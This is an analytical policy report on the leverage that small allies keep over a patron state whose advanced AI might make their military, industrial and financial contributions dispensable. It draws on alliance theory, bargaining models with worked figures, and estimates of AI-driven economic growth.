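# What leverage small allies keep over a patron whose technology makes them dispensable

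## Patrons, small allies and the fears that shape their bargaining

An asymmetric alliance is a security partnership between states of very unequral strength. The stronger state, the patron, offers protection. In return, the weaker state, the small ally, offers things such as land for bases, soldiers, factories, money, votes in international bodies, or public support for the patron's policies. Since 1945 the United States has been the patron in the best-known alliances of this kind, including NATO and the treaties with Japan and South Korea. Each side has leverage to the extent that it can make agreeing better for the other side or refusing worse. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce the small ally's leverage, because a patron with a large enough lead in AI might no longer need its partners' soldiers, factories or money.

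A large country can be a small ally if its relationship with its patron is unequal. Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, urged scholars to drop the category of the "small state" and study unequal relationships instead. Mexico, by his count, has 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy, yet its relationship with the United States is unequal. By the same reasoning, Japan and Germany are small allies of Washington, as are most of the countries that writers on AI policy call middle powers. Long also points out that a relationship can be overwhelmingly unequal in military terms but much less so in economic or diplomatic ones, so a militarily weak ally may still have something to bargain with.

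### How weak allies get their way

In 1971 the American political scientist Robert Keohane observed in "The Big Influence of Small Allies" that governments much weaker than the United States often got far more out of Washington than their strength would predict. He described three routes: formal bargaining between governments, dealings with separate parts of the US government, and appeals to private interests and public opinion inside the United States. James (2021), in *Influencing the United States*, revised Keohane's list, taking the allies' point of view instead of the American one. His framework covers bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora), and bonding, in which an ally cultivates close political or institutional ties with the patron.

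Of these, only bargaining depends directly on what the ally can give or withhold. Lobbying works through the patron's domestic politics, and American politics has many points of entry. Lawfare's *America's Ally Problem* lists diasporas, Congress, think tanks, propaganda and money, and treats Israel as the most skilled at lobbying. In April 2024, the Senate passed a bill with aid for Israel by 79 votes to 18 while the war in Gaza was drawing mass protests across the United States. *Arms for influence?*, a study that draws on cases of US arms sales, describes another method, "loyalty coercion", in which the junior partner stresses its own loyalty, contrasts it with the treatment it receives, and so shames the patron into giving more. The study found that junior partners often constrain their patrons this way and are particularly good at extracting more resources.

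Small allies also gain leverage from their patron's rivals. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that military aid brings the most influence when it comes with conditions, but that Washington is reluctant to set them because its partners can credibly threaten to turn to China, Russia or Iran.

A small ally might keep some influence even if its army lost its military value, because it could still have friends in Congress, appeal to loyalty and turn to a rival willing to sell it arms. It is less clear how long that influence would last. Appeals to loyalty work on a patron that cares what its other allies think, and Washington may care partly because it has needed those allies.

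### Abandonment and entrapment

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in early 2025, European members of NATO have had to ask whether the United States would defend them. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, sees the same risk for Australia, Japan and the Philippines as China grows stronger. Alliance theorists call this the fear of abandonment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, define abandonment as an ally leaving the alliance or withholding its support. The opposite danger is entrapment, in which a state gets involved in an ally's conflict despite sharing the ally's interest only partly or not at all.

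Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, explained why a state has trouble guarding against both abandonment by an ally and entrapment in that ally's wars. A government that worries its ally will drift away can promise help more firmly or take the ally's side in disputes. The ally then has less reason to look for other friends, but also less reason to be cautious, since it expects help if a dispute ends in war. The government that made the promise is now more likely to end up fighting over something it cares little about.

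A government that fears being drawn into a war by its ally can keep its promise vague, or warn that it will stay out of any war the ally provokes. The ally becomes more careful, but it also starts to doubt the promise, and may then make its own terms with the adversary or decline to help when its turn comes.

Bargaining with an ally is harder because the opponent hears the same promises. Snyder noted that a firm, explicit commitment gives a state more leverage over its opponent, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it more bargaining power over its ally. A government therefore has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it, often with the same statement.

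Snyder's main historical case is Europe between 1904 and 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, saw that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany, but he could do little to calm the Germans because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its connection with Britain by extracting a firmer commitment from London. In Snyder's account, the state that needed a partnership less could get the other to commit more, and this "balance of dependence" favoured Russia over France and France over Britain.

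Snyder thought the dilemma was milder when two superpowers face each other. Before 1914 the great powers depended on their allies heavily and about equally, and any of them might change sides, so each had to accommodate its partners. The West European states had no comparable choice during the Cold War. Snyder argued that their security interests would have tied them to the United States even without any cultural affinity. With realignment so unlikely, Washington could conciliate Moscow without the fear of losing allies that had paralysed Grey. Snyder also saw the weakness of the dilemma as a major reason why conflict within NATO persisted.

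Superpowers did not need their allies' help to defend themselves, but they did need to keep those allies out of an adversary's hands. Snyder called this indirect dependence, and he called the need for an ally's help in defence direct dependence. Before 1914, Germany could hold its own against Russia without Austrian help, provided that Russia had not first conquered Austria. In NATO, likewise, the Europeans depended directly on the United States, which depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power.

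Peh and colleagues argue that a weak ally can intensely fear both abandonment and entrapment, since it can neither prevent nor easily escape either. They think it misleading to assign abandonment fears to the weak and entrapment fears to the strong, as most writing on unequal alliances does. A patron worries more about entrapment mainly because it worries so little about abandonment, and it usually has the means to refuse a fight. Weak allies often lack such means. In the late 1950s, for example, Japanese leaders feared that American bases would draw Japan into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and the security treaty of the time gave them no way to influence what Washington did. South Korea's conduct shows the same two fears, according to Peh and colleagues, in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. Seoul consulted Washington, sought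 support from other countries and offered inducements to the North, and had to do so without looking disloyal. Peh and colleagues argue that a weak state that depends heavily on its patron finds it almost impossible to threaten to leave the alliance.

According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to take risks. This is partly because Washington attached conditions to its promises when it distrusted the ally. American leaders have still voiced the fear that an ally could draw them into war. *Dangerous allies* recalls a 2018 interview in which Trump imagined "very aggressive" Montenegrins starting a third world war.

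The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* gives more weight to credibility than RAND does. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States was drawn into the crisis even though its commitment was deliberately vague, because leaders may fear that inaction will make their other promises look empty. The two positions overlap, since RAND also found that concern for reputation has pulled the United States into conflicts. The danger to the patron comes less from reckless small allies than from its own wish to look reliable, and a patron that stopped caring about its reputation with allies would largely avoid that danger.

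### Security in exchange for autonomy

James Morrow, another American political scientist, gave an influential explanation in his 1991 article "Alliances and Asymmetry" of why the United States would want European allies if it did not need their armies for its own defence. He argued that the two sides in many alliances want different things, whereas the older view held that states ally to pool their military strength. Morrow distinguished security, a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it wants to keep, from autonomy, its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A weak state is short of security, but it can offer a strong state more autonomy in return for protection, for instance by providing bases from which to project power or some control over the weak state's foreign and domestic policy. Each gives up some of one good to get more of the other, which scholars call the autonomy–security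 tradeoff.

Morrow tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. The model implies that unequal alliances should last longer than equal ones, and his reasoning applies to allies whom technology makes less useful. When two equals pool their forces, a change in either one's strength upsets the bargain. In a passage quoted in Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow argues that changes in the weaker side's capabilities in an unequal alliance "will not greatly alter the nature of the trade". The weaker state was never offering military strength. If the patron wants a harbour, an airfield or a say over policy, worthless troops do not by themselves end the exchange.

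Miyaoka objects that this picture is too narrow for American alliances after the Second World War, because Washington has wanted both autonomy and military help. The US Senate's Vandenberg Resolution of 1948 required allies to practise "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", and the 1960 treaty with Japan repeats the phrase. Miyaoka therefore divides the alliance with Japan into two layers. In the unequal layer, Japan provides bases and the United States provides strike forces and nuclear deterrence. In the more equal layer, both provide defence and logistics. Japan's part in this second layer has grown since the 1970s, from defending its own territory to supporting American operations in the Indian Ocean and Iraq. Europe has recently felt similar pressure. An article in War on the Rocks describes how the Trump administration compelled governments there to spend drastically more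 on defence while imposing one-sided tariffs.

The objection narrows Morrow's reassurance but does not remove it. If AI makes allied forces redundant, it undermines shared defence but not the exchange of bases for protection, at least until something replaces the bases too. Japan's experience even suggests that military contributions gain an ally less autonomy than one might expect. Japan's concessions did not shrink as its contributions rose. The area of the American bases barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Tokyo went on paying towards their cost. If contributing more gained Japan little autonomy, an ally might also lose little by contributing less. One case is weak evidence, though, and Miyaoka offers other explanations for it, including the alliance's growing missions and the security that Japan itself gets from the bases.

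But Morrow also predicted that a state whose military capabilities grow will demand more autonomy from its partner. A patron that AI made much stronger could therefore keep the alliance but demand more from its ally in return.

Small allies do not always do what their patron asks. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Kim 2025) describes "demand evasion", in which a government avoids answering a repeated and burdensome American demand without provoking punishment. A patron probably would not tolerate as much evasion from an ally it could do without.

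### If the patron no longer needs help

This report tests the premise that AI could let one state do without its allies' military and economic contributions. Autonomous weapons might substitute for allied soldiers, automated factories for allied industry, and domestic growth for allied money. Snyder and Morrow wrote decades before anyone had to consider this possibility, so applying their theories to it is an inference rather than one of their findings.

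This situation has milder precedents. After the Cold War the United States had no great-power rival and could "pick and choose among different alliance partners", as Stephen Walt put it (quoted by Peh and colleagues), yet NATO survived and grew. Drawing on the theorist Kenneth Waltz, *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* suggests that neither the United States nor China will really need allies if their rivalry comes to resemble the Cold War. American alliances, then, have usually survived even when the United States had little need of them. AI would reduce that need further if it also removed the remaining practical uses of an ally.

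The patron would lose less by abandoning the ally, so its threats to leave would be more believable, and the dependence between them would become even more one-sided. The ally's natural response is to commit more in the hope of keeping the stronger partner, as France did with Russia. How much more it would have to offer depends on what each side would have without an agreement.

Indirect dependence would probably fade last. A patron that needs nothing from an ally may still want to deny a rival the ally's territory or industries. AI does not obviously weaken that motive while the rival remains dangerous, though the motive would fade if the patron's lead became so large that the rival's gains no longer mattered. Allies whose loss would strengthen a rival are therefore better protected than allies whose main contribution is troops.

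Any ally that hosts the patron's forces could still face entrapment. An adversary has reason to strike an airfield because of the aircraft on it, regardless of the host's own military strength, and the host may have had no say in the quarrel. The risk could grow, because a host that fears abandonment more will find it harder to refuse the use of its territory in a crisis, and a patron with less at stake in the host's survival has less reason to avoid endangering it.

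## Working out what an ally's cooperation is worth

A foreign ministry can put rough numbers on how much a patron needs an ally. A useful starting point is a sociology paper, *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), which treats power as a property of a relationship, not of a person or group. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if it badly wants what A can provide, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, so the stronger side's advantage is the difference between their levels of dependence.

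Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and therefore take turns. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now has someone else to play with, and Emerson expected A slowly to come to dominate. AI that could do an ally's job would likewise reduce the ally's leverage, even if the ally's contribution stayed just as good.

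Emerson also described four ways the weaker side can restore the balance. It can want less of what the stronger side provides, find other sources, or make the stronger side value the relationship more, often by offering status, which is easy to give. It can also join with others in the same position, so that the stronger side cannot play them off against each other. Some weak parties instead learn to mind the demands less. Emerson called this cost reduction and warned that it need not change the imbalance, so the next demand may be just as hard to refuse.

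### The price of a base

Emerson's rule gives only the direction in which leverage moves. Bargaining theory can also give the amount, but only under some strong assumptions. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the example of a house sale. The owner would accept as little as £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a surplus of £20,000 for them to divide. If both are equally impatient, they will probably split it evenly and agree on £60,000.

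Now take an invented ally that offers its patron a base. Let *v* be the value of the base to the patron and *r* its replacement cost, meaning what the patron would pay to get the same benefit without this ally. Let *c* be the ally's cost of providing the base, including any local anger and the risk of attack. The patron will not pay more than *v*, because it would rather go without, and it will not pay more than *r*, because it would rather use the substitute. Its limit is the smaller of the two, written min(*v*, *r*). The ally will not accept less than *c*. With an even split:

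payment = *c* + (min(*v*, *r*) − *c*) / 2

The payment could be money, protection, weapons, market access or a concession on another issue. If *v* = 10, *r* = 8 and *c* = 2, the surplus is 6 and the payment is 5. If a new technology cuts *r* to 3, the surplus falls to 1 and the payment to 2.5. Once *r* is below 2, the patron can replace the base for less than the ally would accept, so there is no deal.

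| Replacement cost (*r*) | Most the patron would pay | Payment | Ally's gain after its cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | no deal | 0 |

When *r* falls from 8 to 3, the ally loses five-sixths of its gain, even though the base is still open and the patron still prefers it to the substitute. If the ally starts worrying about leverage only when the patron stops using the base, it is too late. But a technology that cuts *r* from 12 to 10 does the ally no harm, because the patron was never going to pay more than 10.

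The ally can limit its loss by lowering its own cost, which is the useful side of Emerson's cost reduction. If it lowers *c* to 1 when *r* is 3, the payment drops to 2, but the ally's gain doubles to 1 and the deal lasts until *r* falls below 1.

The even split is a simplifying assumption, and many small allies would get less than half. Muthoo explains that the more patient side gets the larger share, and that poor countries tend to be more eager for a quick deal than rich ones. A country that fears invasion has even more reason to hurry. If the invented ally could get only a quarter of the surplus, its payment at *r* = 8 would be 3.5 instead of 5.

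Economists also differ on how an alternative affects the price. The formula treats the substitute as the patron's fallback and splits whatever the two sides can gain beyond it. This fits cases where the patron can use the substitute during the talks, or where the talks could collapse at any time. Under the "outside option principle", which Abreu and Manea examine in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, an alternative matters only if it beats what a party would get from an even split without it. Applied to the base, this keeps the payment at 6 until *r* drops below 6. Below that, the payment equals *r*, so the ally keeps its leverage for longer, but the payment then falls twice as fast as under the first formula. At *r* = 3 the ally gains 1, a quarter of what it gained before the patron had a useful substitute. Abreu and Manea also show that other prices are possible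 without further restrictions on how the parties behave, so none of these figures is a forecast.

### Supplying, consenting and doing harm

The formula applies to an ally that supplies something, whether that is the base, troops, factory output or money. Cheaper substitutes reduce what the ally can get in return for any of these.

Other leverage comes from consent that nobody else can give, such as a vote in an organisation that decides by unanimity. No machine can cast another country's vote, so *r* drops out of the calculation. If the vote is worth 10 to the patron and costs the ally 2, the payment is 6 however good the patron's technology becomes. The payment falls only if the patron stops wanting the decision or finds a way round the rule, perhaps by acting through another organisation. Permission to use territory is partly consent, because only the host can grant it, and partly supply,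 because a patron with longer-range aircraft may no longer need that territory.

An ally can also have leverage because a breakdown in the relationship would harm the patron, even if the ally does not intend that harm. Suppose that without a deal the invented ally would let a rival use its harbour, at a cost of 4 to the patron. The patron would then pay up to *r* + 4 as long as *r* is below *v*. At *r* = 3 the payment rises from 2.5 to 4.5. Even at *r* = 1, where the base alone would earn nothing, the two sides can agree on 3.5. The 4 measures what Snyder called indirect dependence.

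A deliberate threat of harm is riskier than an offer of help. The patron may doubt that the ally would carry it out, especially if the rival is the country the ally fears. The patron may also prefer to punish the ally or spend money on limiting the damage. A fall in *r* does not reduce the harm, though a large enough lead over the rival would.

### Stakes, linked issues and divided governments

The value *v* depends on politics in ways the single figure doesn't show, since governments care more about some issues than others. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, advises a small state to ask how far its wishes differ from the great power's current policy, how much the great power's policymakers care about the issue, and whether they agree with each other. An ally with little to offer in exchange may still get its way on an issue that matters enormously at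 home and hardly at all in Washington.

Allies and patrons also link issues. Suppose the invented ally buys protection that is worth 6 to it and costs its patron 1 to provide. An even split puts the price at 3.5. While the base earns 5, the ally receives a net 1.5 from the two deals. When *r* falls to 3 and the base earns only 2.5, the ally owes the patron 1, even though the value and cost of the protection haven't changed. It might pay in policy instead of cash. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) observed in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that an ally can carry part of its burden by making policy concessions instead of providing forces.

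A government can strengthen its bargaining position by making it hard for itself to back down. In Muthoo's example, a government makes public statements before trade talks so that its voters will not tolerate concessions. The harder it would be to go back on those statements, the stronger its position. But if both governments do this and their promises conflict, they may fail to reach a deal that would have suited them both.

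The formula treats the patron as a single decision-maker, although its officials often disagree. Borghard (2014), in *Friends with Benefits?*, asked why governments that sponsor armed groups abroad so often fail to control them. She argues that this is partly because leaders hand the relationship to an intelligence agency or similar body, which then has an interest in continuing it. In the 1980s the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi repeatedly spoiled American attempts to settle the region's conflicts, yet covert American aid to his movement quadrupled between 1986 and the end of the decade. The same can presumably happen with allied states, whose bases and joint projects have defenders in the patron's armed forces and legislature. But rebel groups differ from states in many ways, and some sponsors did abandon the groups they backed. The United States and Iran stopped supporting the Iraqi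 Kurds in 1975, once Iran had got the border agreement it wanted from Baghdad.

### When a patron's threat to leave is believed

A patron can also try to give less in return for an ally's cooperation by threatening to leave. In *Achieving Burden-Sharing*, Blankenship (2025) argues that such a threat makes allies spend more on defence only if they believe the patron might really leave, would lose a lot if it did, and trust it to stay if they comply. Blankenship thinks that how much an ally would lose matters more than how likely the patron is to leave. Even a small chance of abandonment alarms a country that shares a land border with a much stronger enemy.

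His cases come from the 1970s. Members of Congress were calling for American troops to leave Europe, and the Nixon administration told NATO governments that their best hope of preventing this was to spend more. They did, West Germany most of all. Divided government helped the patron in this case, because Nixon could point to a Congress he did not control. Jimmy Carter later promised to withdraw ground forces from South Korea, but his own officials and Congress stopped him. South Korea still raised its defence spending substantially, partly because Carter had made the promise during his election campaign and partly because an American division had already left in 1971.

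A patron's threats to leave fail when allies think it has too much at stake to go. They can also fail when allies expect the patron to leave anyway once they can defend themselves, or when each concession seems to invite another demand. According to Blankenship, a patron gets the most out of its allies when they feel more threatened than it does. AI could produce this situation if it made the patron safer while an ally next to a hostile neighbour felt as threatened as before.

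Patrons have often put less pressure on allies to share the cost of defense than they could have. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, an extract from Blankenship's book, explains that an ally that can defend itself needs the patron less and may go its own way, so the patron has to choose between saving money and keeping control. Very small allies have little to contribute, and the largest might leave if they armed themselves fully, so Blankenship expects medium-sized allies to face the most pressure. If AI made the patron indifferent to whether its large allies stayed, they would lose this protection from pressure too. The patron might still want to restrain them for other reasons, such as preventing them from building nuclear weapons.

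Recent events in NATO fit much of this argument. Friedman and Graefrath (2026), in *Stop bargaining with Europe, start leaving*, think allies found Trump's threats more credible than those of earlier presidents and responded more energetically. In June 2025 the allies pledged to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, 3.5 per cent on defence and 1.5 per cent on related infrastructure. Friedman and Graefrath, who write for the think tank Defense Priorities, want American troops to leave Europe. They consider the pledges nearly worthless and complain that Europe outmanoeuvred Trump, since the American military presence there was still mostly unchanged in May 2026. If they are right, the Europeans kept American protection by promising to spend more by 2035.

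It is hard to say how much of the extra spending was due to the threats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary* gives Trump much of the credit for all 32 members now meeting the older 2 per cent target, but adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave them reason to spend more. The bargain may not last. PBS's *Can NATO allies deliver on promises to increase military spending* reported that by July 2026, after European governments had resisted helping in the war against Iran, the Pentagon was indicating that it would reduce troops and bases in Europe. An article in Lawfare quotes the Pentagon describing its cuts as "an opportunity for allies" to show that they had heard Trump's call. Allies that have already promised more spending and still lose troops have less reason to believe that complying will keep the remaining troops in place.

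### Why the largest ally used to pay the most

Before Blankenship, the standard explanation of who pays in an alliance gave threats little role. Olson and Zeckhauser asked why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than European countries that were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves. They argued that an alliance produces a collective good. If NATO deters an attack, every member benefits whether or not it has paid, and protecting one more member usually costs the others little.

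They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same defence costs. On its own, each would buy defence until one more unit was no longer worth the price. Big Atlantis values defence more and so would buy more. When the two become allies, Big Atlantis already provides more defence than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so in the simplest version of the model Little Atlantis buys none. In a fuller version, free defence leaves Little Atlantis richer, and it may spend part of that gain on more defence. Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits.

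Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces budgets in 1964. Bigger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 per cent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the theory allows for countries that spend more because their forces also serve purely national aims.

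They doubted that the United States could use threats to get a fairer split. By signing the treaty, it had given up its best threat, which was to refuse to defend a country that did not pay. Expelling a member might hand it to the enemy. A large country also loses more than a small one if it withholds its contribution, and gains less from hard bargaining, because the most it can win is a small addition to the alliance's forces. Blankenship accepts that allies have an incentive to spend too little, but thinks scholars in this tradition underestimate what patrons can extract from allies and overestimate how much patrons want to.

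Later tests partly support the theory. In *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024) estimated, from data on 27 members, that when all of a country's allies permanently raise their defence spending by 1 per cent, the country cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over 15 years, but by very little in the first year. This suggests that members do free ride, but that the effect builds slowly. Meanwhile, the link between a member's size and the share of GDP it spends on defence has weakened. Poland spends 4.3 per cent of GDP and the United States 3.19 per cent, according to Reason (2026), although in dollars the United States still spent more in 2025 than all the other members combined, $838 billion against $574 billion.

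Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, note that before the First World War, Britain and Germany contributed less to their alliances than the poorer Russia and Austria-Hungary, a pattern that size does not explain. In their model, the state that starts a joint action bears most of the cost, and its ally's offer depends on how easily the initiator could find another partner. Suppose an action costs 1.4 and is worth 1 to each of two allies, so neither would pay for it alone. If finding another partner is too hard, the ally need offer only 0.4. The initiator pays the remaining 1 and gains nothing overall, while the ally gains 0.6. As the search becomes easier, the ally has to offer more. Once it becomes very easy, the ally no longer offers enough to stop the initiator looking elsewhere. Fang and Ramsay use this to explain both Europe's falling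 contributions after the Cold War and Washington's use of temporary coalitions. Capable AI would be another easily found partner. If it brought the cost of acting alone below 1, the patron would no longer need any partner's contribution.

Olson and Zeckhauser's result depends on the large country wanting the shared good more than anyone else does. A patron that cared little about European or Asian security would not overpay for it. By their reasoning, if two allies have equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy pays a larger share of the costs than it gets of the benefits. A frightened small ally with an indifferent patron could end up overpaying in this way, and Poland's spending may be an early sign of this.

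The ally might still benefit from defenses the patron buys for itself, but only if they also protect the ally. American forces that deterred a Soviet attack on Germany also protected Belgium at almost no extra cost. A missile shield over American territory would not protect Belgium, and a patron could refuse to share an AI system that defends computer networks. It could charge for such protection because it could exclude allies that did not pay. Olson and Zeckhauser remarked that countries that simply trade sites for bases need not have any common interest, and that enemies would find such a deal just as useful. An indifferent patron would treat its allies in much the same way, and the price it paid for a base would depend on the cost of the substitute.

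## Judging how far AI replaces what allies contribute

The idea that a very strong state can do without its allies predates AI. Kenneth Waltz set it out in 1979 in *Theory of International Politics*, using a contrast that Snyder later used too. Waltz argued that losing one ally could decide a war before 1914, whereas each Cold War superpower drew most of its strength from its own economy and arsenal. Allied forces were still welcome, but no single ally could change the balance of power by leaving, so a superpower could plan its strategy around its own interests.

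In 1966, President Charles de Gaulle pulled French forces out of NATO's integrated military command and told the United States to remove its troops and bases from France. NATO's military headquarters moved from outside Paris to Belgium the next year. The Americans lost airfields and supply depots, but the balance between NATO and the Soviet bloc hardly changed.

The French case is weaker evidence that technology can replace allies, because it was mostly other allies that replaced France. Belgium took NATO's headquarters, and West Germany and Britain went on hosting American forces. France also stayed in the treaty. A patron may be able to spare any one ally and still need most of them. AI would be different if it could replace all of them at once.

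Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear threats partly because they cost less than matching the size of the Soviet army. This made allied infantry less valuable, yet Washington signed defence treaties with South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, and supported West Germany's entry into NATO in 1955. American bombers and early missiles needed foreign sites within range of their targets, and Washington wanted to keep allied territory out of Soviet control. Once the Soviet Union could hit American cities with its own nuclear weapons, American nuclear threats became less believable. Allied soldiers became more valuable again, and the Kennedy administration pressed the Europeans for more conventional troops.

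Waltz's reasoning may also leave out part of what holds an alliance together. *Why NATO Endures* contrasts NATO with most alliances before 1939, whose members often feared each other as future rivals. NATO's members are nearly all democracies that encourage each other to grow stronger, and the book argues that this gives the alliance "hidden strengths" that have kept it going. This offers small allies some reassurance, though no NATO member has ever been able to do everything alone.

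A ministry assessing AI should check what the new systems still need from abroad and how soon a rival will have them too. The answers vary a good deal across allies' contributions.

### Troops and intelligence

In the war in Ukraine, small drones have taken over much of the work of artillery and infantry. The typical weapon is the first-person-view drone, which a soldier steers through a video link. If software did the steering, a patron would need fewer allied soldiers to strike and scout. It would still need launch sites, repair crews, ammunition and people to control a town after the fighting moved on.

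New weapons can also make an ally more useful. Frank Hoffman, in *Expanding Diffusion Theory* (2026), a guest article on the Australian strategist Mick Ryan's site, suggests that clever middle powers can be "smart movers" in adopting disruptive military technology. An ally with recent experience of drone warfare, which its patron may lack, is harder to replace than one that offers only more riflemen.

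AI also creates some new guard duty. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. Data centres are large and fixed, so a patron whose power depends on them needs air defences around them, including around any it has built in allied countries.

In intelligence work, AI does best at analysis. Present systems can translate intercepted messages, sort satellite photographs and search software for flaws, so an ally that mainly supplies linguists and analysts offers little the patron cannot get elsewhere. Collection is harder to replace. A radar in the Norwegian Arctic can track Russian launches because of where it stands, and human sources work with a particular service because they trust it. By making analysis easier, AI may even make collection more valuable, because the patron can use more of what comes in.

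Better hacking could reduce a patron's need for foreign listening posts. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) expect that if AI progress accelerates, companies will build models with cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, the most advanced model from the American company Anthropic. A patron with such a model might spy on an adversary's networks from home.

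### Factories and researchers

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, told 80,000 Hours that a cure designed by AI still has to be tested, and somebody has to build the plant to make it. He said the same of robots and military equipment. AI can already help with design, planning and quality control, but production still needs a factory.

The United States also does not lead in the machines it would need to replace allied industry. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), China accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. American suppliers are less dominant in robotics than in general-purpose AI, and Japanese manufacturers have decades of production data that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. An American effort to replace allied factories would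 probably begin by buying allied machines and know-how, most clearly in chip production.

This protection may be temporary. Reed, who interviewed Leicht, points out that the United States would have an incentive to re-industrialise and cut its partners out. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a rough idea of the timing. It estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that automates both mental and physical work. At that rate, $1 trillion of automated plant would grow to $512 trillion in nine years, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital the world has now. Forethought later added that the doublings might come faster. A patron that wanted to replace only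 what its allies make would need much less time.

An ally's researchers are more exposed to replacement by AI than its factories are. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. They expect the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

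AI's record in research is uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result may change. For now, an ally that supplies programmers is at greater risk of being replaced than one that supplies laboratories, hospitals willing to run trials, or scientists who choose good problems.

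### Markets and money

AI cannot directly replace foreign customers. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* argues that a profitable industry that uses AI, or perhaps just a consumer market, can give American and Chinese companies a reason to serve a country. According to Brookings, five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Sales abroad help them recover that money.

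Growth at home could make those sales less important. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world's economy is about three times as large. If the American share rose to 70 per cent, the rest of the world's economy would be less than half the size of America's. Foreign customers might then spend more than ever and still have less influence over American companies.

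Allied money matters for a similar reason, since AI at present increases the need for capital. But public money from allies is small beside what American companies raise privately. Private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, while the European Union's programme for large AI computing centres aims at about €30 billion of public and private money in all. Allied savings are a larger resource. In a later essay on middle powers, Forethought suggests that governments invest billions or even trillions in leading AI companies once those companies list their shares, in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies would have less reason to accept such conditions if AI made them rich enough to pay for their own expansion.

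### Could one country outgrow its allies?

Forethought says in its later essay that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would by default make the United States economically dominant, with, for example, 99 per cent of world output. Even a large ally's factories, customers and savings would then be minor. The argument for this figure is in the 2025 essay, which is more tentative.

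It begins with the way economies compound. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. AGI could break this pattern because a country could turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with a formula:

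Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The formula implies a growth rate of *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If *k* is 0.001, two hypothetical economies with outputs of 60 and 40 start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
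|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the divergence occurs in the last two years. Soon after that, the formula gives infinite output for the larger economy, which is impossible, so the formula can describe only a phase of growth.

The calculation also assumes that the two economies neither trade nor learn from each other. If countries can trade, the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States has a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would put the United States at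 about 70 per cent. This comparison makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, since eight times a quarter would exceed total world output.

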